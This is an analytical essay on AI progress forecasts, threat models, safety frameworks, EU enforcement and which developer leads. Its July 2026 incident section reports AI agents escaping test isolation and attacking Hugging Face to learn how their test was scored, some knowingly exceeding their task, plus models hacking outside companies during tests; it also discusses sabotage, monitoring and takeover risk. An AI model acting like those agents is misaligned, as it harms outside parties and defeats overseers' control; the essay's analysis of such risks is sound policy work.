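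Davidson thinks METR's assessment is strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research, because AI was already better at it than he had realised and was improving faster. He changed his mind only moderately about whether progress would then keep accelerating. The doubling rules out the view, which he had seen economists endorse, that a shortage of chips would cancel out almost any gain in research labour. It does not settle whether the shortage will slow progress once the pace reaches five or ten times the old one. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

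### Whose forecasts held up

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and not by much. Todd found that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

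| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of programming task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
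| AI solves an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd scored his own forecasts along with everyone else's, but he reported his misses. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected AI to have little effect on jobs or economic output by late 2026. So the course Narayanan and Kapoor expected fits the economy so far, while *AI 2027* has been closer on the models' progress.

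An earlier survey had similar results. The AI Digest asked 421 people, most of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, to forecast 2025. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the answers, found that the median forecasts were about right on most tests of AI ability. The forecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did.

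Everyday experience with AI can also mislead planners. After the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI research was about to speed up enormously, a reader who used AI at work every day told him "this is not what I am seeing at all". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replies that he had spent a year and a half arguing that AI's poor ability to learn on the job made it less useful in offices. The reader may well be right about his own job, but planners can learn little from his experience about research at companies whose best models the public can't use yet.

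Forecasters often changed their minds during this period. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), the *AI 2027* team moved to later dates during 2025 for AI that outdoes the best human programmers, closer to the 2032 forecast by FutureSearch's more sceptical team. FutureSearch had expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow progress. In April 2026 it still thought all three were real, but doubted they would cause as much delay, and moved its own date to 2031.

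*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August, his median was November 2027. In November, after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up at under 4 per cent. All of them now expected that in 2027 an AI company would be able to replace its human researchers entirely, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

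By the end of November 2026, forecasts of AI progress still varied widely. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 and possibly in 2027, although earlier in 2026 he would have said this would take most of a decade. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more alarmed. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

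Ege Erdil expects the longest wait for full automation, with a median date of 2040. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil put the chance at about 20 per cent that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. They agreed that the gap between them was not very large and that the world needs a workable plan either way.

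### A law that takes 18 months to start

In late 2026, members of the US Congress were discussing a draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to the newsletter Transformer. That is a reasonable time to hire and train inspectors, and it would be short for most industries.

On Epoch AI's index, the best model's score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The models that the inspectors would meet on their first day depend on what happens to that pace:

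- At the recent trend: 14 × 1.5 = 21 points beyond the models that existed when the law passed
- At 1.4 times the trend, METR's figure for all developers: 14 × 1.4 × 1.5 ≈ 29 points
- At twice the trend: 28 × 1.5 = 42 points

In the last case, the law would start after the equivalent of three years of progress at the old rate. This is a rough illustration, because the 14-point trend already includes some of the speed-up that METR measured, and a point on the index doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of danger. But the 42-point figure is also based on the pace doubling once and then staying constant. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, the gap will be larger.

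The delay does the most damage to rules that name particular tests or abilities. Best scores on FrontierMath went from 24 per cent at the end of 2024 to 94 per cent 21 months later, so a law that used the test to identify the most dangerous models would have been nearly useless by then. Tests are also getting harder to replace. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for automated research are becoming more difficult to measure. Legislators can allow for this by letting a regulator choose the tests and by starting the simplest duties at once, since a company needs little time to hand over safety results it already has.

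Waiting for forecasters to agree would not have helped Congress choose. Kokotajlo's median date moved by about two years between January and August 2026, more than the 18 months the measures need to start. Anyone who relaxed because forecasts slipped to later dates in 2025 would have had to reverse course by April 2026.

### Which mistake costs more

If a government prepares for an AI takeoff in 2027 and it doesn't come, some of its preparations will still be useful, including better security at data centres, trained inspectors and a legal power to demand information. A pause in development would do much more harm, because it would also delay whatever good the technology might do. People who have heard one false alarm also pay less attention to the next. Voters may resent that the government spent money on an emergency that never came and had no plan for AI slowly taking over their work.

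A government that plans for decades of AI progress and gets months has a worse problem than one that expects progress too soon. Its inspectors are still in training, the law's tests are out of date, and there may be no later chance to put things right if AI systems have slipped out of human control or a small group has used them to take power. A government that expects progress too soon can usually correct its mistake and gets a little evidence of it each year, while evidence that progress is faster than planned may come all at once.

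Whether a precaution is worth buying still depends on the odds of the fast course. If those odds are 50 per cent and the precaution reliably prevents the loss, it is worth buying whenever the loss is more than twice its cost. At Erdil's 20 per cent, the loss has to be more than five times the cost. If the precaution works only half the time, those thresholds rise to four and ten. The possible loss is so much larger than the cost of inspectors and secure data centres that Erdil and Kokotajlo should agree they are worth paying for. They have more reason to disagree about a long pause, which costs far more and which a rival country might not join.

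## AI plans and the assumed source of danger

Erdil and Kokotajlo could agree to pay for secure data centres and trained inspectors, but somebody still has to decide which threats the data centres should protect against and what the inspectors should look for. A company that expects thieves to steal its models will put most of its defences at the edge of its network. Those defences can do little about a model that causes harm while the company's own staff are running it.

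### Five threat models

Most plans for advanced AI depend on one or more of five threat models:

- Misuse: for example, people use AI to make a biological weapon or break into computer systems.
- AI acting against its developers: the danger that DeepMind's plan calls misalignment.
- Accidents at scale: nobody means any harm, but a fault spreads through systems that many organisations depend on.
- Seizure of power: a small group, perhaps inside an AI company or a government, uses AI to take control of a country.
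- Gradual loss of control: people hand one decision after another to AI systems because each step is convenient, until they can no longer take the decisions back.

Planners have given possible sources of AI danger very unequal attention. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested the US government's readiness against three scenarios: a powerful system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a model, and users get round the safeguards on a released model to develop biological weapons. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) thinks much of the planning has gone into extremes such as human extinction, but expects frequent "normal accidents". This is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures in systems so complex and tightly linked that small faults combine in ways nobody can foresee.

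### What the frameworks and laws cover

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that tie safeguards to what their models can do. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. The stronger safeguards it planned in October 2024 were meant to guard against human attackers. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), filters and monitoring would stop people from using a released model to make weapons, and tighter security would stop outsiders from stealing the model.

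Anthropic later added its own models to the list of dangers. In February 2026 it published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, put sabotage first among the autonomy threats. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets four thresholds that fit the five threat models unevenly.

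| Threat model | Threshold in Anthropic's policy | When the safeguards mostly act |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse for chemical or biological weapons | Two, for known and for new weapons | When people use the model |
| Misuse for hacking | None of its own | When people use the model, under general usage rules |
| AI acting against its developers | One, for AI with wide access that people rely on heavily | During internal use |
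| Accidents at scale | None | – |
| Seizure of power | Part of the threshold for automated research | During internal use |
| Gradual loss of control | None | – |

The protection against a seizure of power is weaker than it looks in the table. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, developers should prevent any insider, including the chief executive, from bypassing the rules on how staff may use it. But it makes this recommendation to the whole industry and does not promise to follow it alone. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and have AI check the logs for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. Even that is a change from May 2025, when the company's security standard did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders.

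The plans leave out accidents and gradual loss of control because their thresholds are based on whether one model could contribute to a catastrophe. A $50 million accident would not count as a catastrophe, even if it were one of a thousand that together cost $50 billion. If people hand over control to AI a little at a time, there may never be a model that crosses a threshold.

These frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework that covers risks from internal use as well as from release. But the framework has to address only catastrophes, which the law defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

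The AI Act is broader. It requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, test the models, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to the compliance firm Nemko Digital. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to the market and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission also maintains that developers' duties include preventing loss of control and run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). If so, European law covers all three stages: before release, after release and during internal use.

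### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities by running many AI agents, which it had meant to isolate from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated, and that about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

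Two METR researchers and one from another safety organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. This was too much for them to read, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse it, and METR warns that this AI is often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication. METR said that nothing important to the conclusions was removed, apart from what the report notes.

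The agents broke into Hugging Face without instructions from a human attacker. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and said that two models had taken part, one of them unreleased, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later report that a model it used only for internal research had the broadest confirmed role. A safety check at release would have come too late for that model. Filters that refuse dangerous requests from the public would not have helped either, because no customer was using the agents.

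Wasil and colleagues partly foresaw this in a 2024 loss-of-control scenario, in which a company uses a new model for its own research while its safety team worries that the model may soon be able to hack its way out. But the model in their scenario was speeding up AI research tenfold and came close to deceiving the scientists overseeing it. The agents in July did real damage to an outside company well before AI had reached that point.

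Including a threat in a framework did not protect a company from a milder version of it. Anthropic already had a threshold for misaligned AI when it disclosed at the end of July that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). The threshold concerns sabotage that would permanently raise the odds of a global catastrophe, and the hacks fell far short of that.

In September Google said that one of its Gemini models had got into the systems of three real companies during a security test. According to Soares, the model thought it was staying within the limits of the test. The Google case therefore looks mostly like an accident, whereas the agents at OpenAI knew they were going beyond their task. If a model misunderstands the limits, clearer instructions and tighter containment may be enough. If it understands the limits and ignores them, containment protects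 outsiders during the test, but the model remains just as likely to do the same after release, so the developer also has to change the model's training.

### Does European law reach a test?

The AI Act exempts "research, testing and development" on models that a company has not yet placed on the market or put into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear what happens when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems, as the regulatory news service MLex (2026) explains.

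Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, thinks the law does not apply. In Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), he called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes. He said the law's drafters never envisaged such escapes.

The Commission and its supporters have offered three ways round the exemption:

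- The escape ends it. An official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once an escaped model affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.
- Internal use may already count as placing a model on the market. The Commission told MLex that this was possible and that it would judge each case separately. Andrš also argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases.
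- The offence may be poor risk assessment. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The laboratory comparison is the easiest to defend. Lawmakers excluded real-world testing from the exemption, presumably because it can hurt people who have not agreed to it, and an escaped model can do the same. But on this reading the Commission can act only after the damage, and only if the damage reaches Europe. Treating internal use as market placement would let it act earlier but would leave little of the exemption. The risk-assessment argument would be the most useful for prevention, since a company would have to consider escapes before running the test, but it works only if the duty applies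 during testing, which is disputed.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to settle its interpretation soon. He told MLex that deciding case by case gives companies too little certainty, and that the Act would need updating if the exemption did cover such escapes. The Act regulates products on a market, so it is hard to apply to a dangerous model that nobody sells. American deposit insurance had a similar limit, since it protected only firms that were legally banks.

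The Commission's enforcement powers have the same limitation. Scannell says the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules, cannot keep a model off the European market, but Soares reports that since August it has been able to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. Even if Soares is right, a recall would not affect a model that only the company's own staff use. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests that regulators could instead require limits on a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

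Enforcement also depends on regulators hearing about incidents. The Next Web reported that Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that Brussels had learned of the July attack "from a corporate blog". The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier escape in May, so it evidently thinks the Act already applies to at least some accidents during testing. In early December it was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to its questions. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January.

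### Biology: a threat that has not appeared

Developers have spent years preparing for someone to make a biological weapon with AI's help, and no such attack had come to light by December 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether AI gave novices the necessary laboratory skills. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks modelled on making a virus. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

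The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the other procedures. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

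So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues designed it expecting about 19 per cent to succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the success rates they saw, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting one that tripled them.

Take a planner who had thought it equally likely, before the trial, that AI doubled the odds or made no difference. If AI doubled them, a trial like this would find nothing 64 per cent of the time. If AI made no difference, it would find nothing about 95 per cent of the time. After the null result, the chance that AI doubles the odds is:

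0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 0.40

So the planner's estimate should fall from 50 to 40 per cent. The same calculation for a tripling gives 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.95), or about 22 per cent. The trial is therefore decent evidence that AI did not transform what novices could do in 2025, but only weak evidence that it gave them no help.

Hong and colleagues list other limits. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate, sometimes simplified tasks. The study used models from mid-2025. Later models may help more, and more skilled users may get more help. The researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI companies, helped fund the study but had no authority over its design.

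Nearly five months after the results came out, Anthropic kept its biology safeguards and promised to maintain or strengthen them. Its lower threshold concerns people with basic technical training, such as a science degree. Most of the trial's participants were science and technology undergraduates, so the result is directly relevant to that threshold, but only for models a year older than the ones the policy governed. It has little relevance to the higher threshold, which concerns helping well-funded teams develop new weapons.

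Keeping the safeguards looks sound given how much the models had improved and how much harm a single mistake could do. The company also exempts trusted users from the filters, which reduces the burden on legitimate researchers. But anyone who claimed that 2025 models already made novices dangerous should be less confident after the trial.

### What a quiet record proves

Defenders of a safeguard can reply that the absence of a threat so far doesn't prove the plan wrong. If the chance of an attack was 2 per cent a year, three years would pass without one about 94 per cent of the time (0.98³). Even at 20 per cent a year, three years without an attack would be about as likely as not. Such a short period can show that attacks are not very frequent, but it reveals almost nothing about the risk of rare disasters.

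The safeguard may also be the reason there has been no attack, just as deposit insurance prevents the bank runs it would otherwise have to pay for. But anyone could use this argument to defend any precaution indefinitely, so planners need evidence that doesn't depend on waiting for an attack. The biology trial is a good example because the researchers used AI models without the usual safety filters, so the filters can't explain the low success rates. Developers could also publish how many serious attempts their filters block, and check whether people misuse models that have weaker protection. They could say in advance what result would persuade them to relax a safeguard, such as a larger trial with current models that again found no benefit.

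### Rebuilding everything around July

The opposite danger is that governments and companies will rebuild all their safeguards around the July attack, as the SEC once rebuilt its rules around the run of 2008. They could seal every test environment and send inspectors to check the seals, taking staff away from work on biology or released products. According to Fortune, the EU was adding only 38 people to its AI Office when the new powers began, so each inspector assigned to test environments leaves one fewer for other work.

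In its first questions to developers, the AI Office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). It also asked about testing by outsiders and monitoring after release, and it sent the questions to more than 30 companies.

METR wants independent investigators to look for the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training taught the models to behave this way and whether the developer's planned fixes would address that. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A government in a hurry may prefer to ban internet access during security tests. Such a ban would have prevented some of the harm in 2026, but it would not stop a model with the same tendencies from breaking rules while writing software for a customer.

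The known incidents are also a biased sample. Each involved systems outside the company, whose owners could notice and complain. A model that quietly weakened its developer's safety research would leave no outside victim, and Anthropic expects that sabotage serious enough to be irreversible would generally go unnoticed. Independent experts advising the Commission have also raised concerns that many incidents go unreported. A planner who counted the 2026 incidents would conclude that AI mostly endangers other companies' servers, but that may only be the easiest harm to see.

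Lagodinsky's version of the lesson would apply to more than hacking. He argues that the risk arises when the technology exists, not when a company offers it to the public. If safety duties began as soon as a system existed, they would cover an agent that escapes from a test, a model that sabotages research, an insider who misuses an unreleased system and a thief who steals one. They would do little about ordinary accidents among the AI agents companies already use every day. For those, Jackson recommends that governments and firms also prepare to absorb the damage and recover, because some accidents will happen however well developers test their models.

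## AI plans and the assumed leader

A safety duty that begins as soon as a dangerous system exists still needs someone to carry it out. Many AI plans assume in advance who that will be, usually an American company a few months ahead of its rivals. If five companies build such a system in the same month, none of them will have those extra months, however well they have prepared.

### Four assumptions about the lead

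People who say that someone "leads" in AI can mean four different things:

- Whichever developer is ahead will be months ahead of the next.
- A particular company will be the one ahead.
- American developers will be ahead of Chinese ones.
- Closed models, whose weights only their developers hold, will stay well ahead of open-weight models.

One kind of lead in AI can exist without the others. American companies could all be far ahead of China but level with one another. If one of them published the weights of its best model, open-weight models would catch up immediately, but Chinese researchers would be no better at training models than before.

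Being wrong about which company leads has different consequences from being wrong about the size of its lead. Suppose a plan relies on Google being six months ahead. If OpenAI turns out to be six months ahead instead, it can still use part of that lead for safety work, though planners will have to persuade a different chief executive. If Google is ahead by only a week, no company has enough of a lead to do this.

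### What planners want a lead for

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for a national lead in AI in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a lead of one or two years over China would let the United States slow down at a dangerous moment to get safety right, but that a lead of one or two months would be too short. He also expected the government to take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028. At the end of 2026, private companies still ran the leading American projects.

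*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out five plans, ordered by how much political will they need. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, the safety organisation that helped METR investigate the July incident.

| Plan | Who has to act | Time gained | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and keep takeoff slow |
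| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Concentrate on safety work |
| C | The leading company | 2–9 months | Work on misalignment, then hand over to AI quickly and perhaps untidily |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Almost none | Get safety research out of AI with limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to build political will |

"Handing over" means letting AI systems run AI research, including work on making their successors safe. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. He thinks most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, which makes the leaders and staff of AI companies especially important.

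Plans B and C depend on different leads. In Plan C, the lead belongs to one company, so an American rival can erase it as easily as a Chinese one. In Plan B, the government can slow all American companies together, so only the lead over foreign developers matters.

A company also can't safely use up its whole lead. If it is two months ahead and stops for two months, it restarts level with a rival that may have done no safety work, and then has to match that rival's pace.

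*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, invents a leading company called OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one, and puts its rivals three to nine months behind. The scenario assumes there will be a clear leader without guessing which company it will be.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, starts from the worry that someone will get too far ahead in AI. They expect that if a government saw a rival state about to gain a decisive advantage, it would sabotage the rival's project, first by hacking and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. They think fear of such sabotage should stop either side from trying to dominate.

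For that to work, each government has to see how advanced the other's AI is and have something to attack. If an open-weight model is nearly as good as the best closed one, thousands of people hold copies and destroying a data centre achieves little. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also want governments to track AI chips and keep the weights of dangerous models secure.

### A plan to give the lead away

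In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that the United States use its lead to negotiate an end to the AI race. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this course Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the scenario, explains the agreement at its centre:

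1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
2. They find the existing chips. The group estimates that they could locate 98.5 per cent.
3. They move the chips into data centres that both sides' auditors can inspect.
4. They set one ceiling on how capable AI may become, and raise it for both countries at the same time.

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded that July, Kokotajlo says the agreement would let other companies and countries catch up with the leaders, because companies would have to publish their research and could not use AI to accelerate it suddenly. Once the agreement was working, it would matter very little who had been ahead when it began.

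A country could still cheat and pull ahead in secret. The group calculates that a country hiding the remaining 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That estimate is questionable, because the hidden project could read everyone else's published methods and would only need to supply the computing power.

Reaching the agreement depends much more on who is ahead. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably believe time is on their side. He expects them to want a deal if they realise America's larger supply of chips will keep it in front, since a tie would then be an improvement. Americans have the opposite incentive, and he suspects they are less likely to want a deal because a country in the lead tends to think things are going well.

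A wide gap gives China a reason to sign and makes the United States reluctant, while a narrow gap does the opposite. The agreement needs a gap in between, or a shared fear strong enough to outweigh either side's reluctance. Kokotajlo hopes that incidents like the Hugging Face attack will produce that fear.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that both governments could fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who sets the ceiling and who inspects military sites. Friedman adds that a scenario meant to test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy needs. The objection is fair, and the group partly concedes it by putting the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5 to 20 per cent.

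Kokotajlo now thinks it would have been better for the United States to regulate its own companies first. One of his ideas is to make them use 80 per cent of their computing power for customers and 20 per cent for research and training, which he thinks now take up perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. He argues that China would gain only a little, because its developers rely heavily on American ideas, leaked secrets and the outputs of American models, and so would slow down too.

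This argument assumes that Chinese companies are following American ones. Copying can bring a developer close to the frontier, but a Chinese company that began to make the important discoveries itself would no longer slow down when the Americans did.

### How close the race became

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its scenario *AI 2027* and found the race closer than it had predicted. It estimated the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months, compared with three to nine in the scenario. Greenblatt's Plan C assumes a lead of at least two months, so by this estimate most of the situations he had described four months earlier no longer existed.

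One reader of the grading post objected that the group had not said which company was ahead. He doubted the question had an answer, because the companies had focused on different things and each was better at some of them.

The rankings soon supported him. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, combines many tests into a single index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 23 October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 58 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was second with 55, and Moonshot had promised to publish the model's weights within two weeks. The best models from OpenAI and Google had 53.

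Five days later Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, as Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Anthropic took it back in November with Claude Fable 5.2. A plan that named any one company as the leader would have been wrong for part of that time.

Researchers disagree more about how far open-weight models are behind, partly because they measure different things:

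- Overall scores: Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts how long open-weight models take to reach scores that closed models reached earlier. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.
- An average over the year: Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by about four months on its index since January 2026.
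- Length of task: Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on how long a task AI can complete, and puts the lag at about 4.4 months.
- Public and private tests: *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests. Open-weight models trail by roughly four to six months on tests with public questions, and by eight to ten months on those with private ones.
- Cybersecurity: Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

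The gap between public and private tests suggests that the narrower figures make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can train a model, deliberately or by accident, on public test questions. Mozilla also has an interest in the result, since it promotes open software, though its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

Mozilla's data show how the race might go from here. The length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months is 4.4 ÷ 5.5 = 0.8 of a doubling. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^0.8). Open-weight models double every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the open-weight models would catch up in:

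0.8 ÷ (1 ÷ 3.9 − 1 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 11 months

A developer copying another can move faster than the one it copies, but would probably slow down as it ran out of things to copy. Even so, the calculation shows that the assumption could fail well within the period most AI plans cover.

The gap between American and Chinese developers currently looks much like the gap between closed and open-weight models, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The two gaps could quickly become different. Mozilla reports that a major American laboratory returned to publishing weights in the summer of 2026, and that officials in Washington debated a ban and decided against it. A strong American release would help Chinese companies and everyone else at once, and chip controls could not prevent this.

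### What public scores leave out

All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. Companies also have models that they use only internally, and outsiders don't know how far ahead of the public models these are. Suppose a closed developer's best internal model is four months ahead of its best public one, while an open-weight developer publishes everything as soon as it is ready. If the closed developer's public model leads by three months, its real lead is seven. Two American companies with equal public scores could also have internal models that are months apart.

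Plan C needs this lead, which is also the hardest one to observe. A company may not know it is ahead, since it can't see its rivals' internal models either. Its leaders might race against a competitor that is half a year behind, or pause for safety without noticing that a competitor is passing them. A reader of the AI Futures Project's grading suspected that companies now release new models within about a month, but he described this as speculation. Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users when it took first place, so even the rankings can include models that most people can't use.

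Scores also measure how capable one copy of a model is, not how many copies its owner can run. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled the earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, as Krywko reported in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). A shortage of computing capacity means lost sales for a chatbot company, but it could decide the race for a company trying to automate AI research, because ten thousand AI researchers can try far more ideas than a hundred equally good ones.

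Planners who worry about misuse also need to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in the specific dangerous skill. While only closed models have that skill, their developers can filter requests and ban users. Once an open-weight model has it, anyone can remove the filters, so the lag is the time defenders have to prepare. The average lag over many skills may be much longer than the lag in the one that matters.

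Even a long lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones can be too short if defenders are slow. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Better closed models existed at the time, but they did not protect users still waiting for an update.

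### How a clear lead could return

A planner who concludes from 2026 that nobody will ever be clearly ahead could be making the same mistake in reverse, because a large lead could return in several ways.

A short lead could become much more valuable if AI research speeds up. Suppose two companies follow the same path and the second is always two months behind. If progress becomes ten times faster, those two months will contain 20 months of progress at the old rate. The best score on Epoch AI's index had been rising by 14 points a year, so a four-month lag was worth about 4.7 points. At twice that pace, it would be worth about 9.3. The average gap between closed and open-weight models in 2026 was eight points, roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

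A faster pace does not by itself give the leader more time. To extend a two-month lead to six months, a company has to gain more from automation than its rival will gain at the same stage, perhaps because it has more chips or keeps its best model to itself. If it sells that model, its rivals can use it for their own research.

Chips are the main reason to expect an American lead over China to grow. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes the democracies' advantage in computing power as substantial and credits export controls with protecting it. It regards Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" in model quality and concludes that the main task is to avoid squandering the advantage. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it would gain from the controls it recommends, but Moonshot's shortage in July is independent evidence that Chinese developers lack computing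 power.

Publishing a model's weights partly gets around the chip shortage. Krywko explains that other organisations can then run Kimi on their own machines, so Moonshot does not have to serve every user itself. This helps Moonshot win customers but not train its next model. Kokotajlo would either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them, because smuggling leaves even the Chinese government unsure where its chips are, and any agreement would require it to account for them.

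Closed developers could also pull ahead by learning from their users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies this as the first clear technical area in which they could dominate. A company that runs its own model can see which answers people accept and continually train on that feedback, while a developer that gives its weights away sees little of how people use the copies. The newsletter still predicts that open-weight models will spread in repetitive business tasks, and that the long-term contest will depend more on money than on ability.

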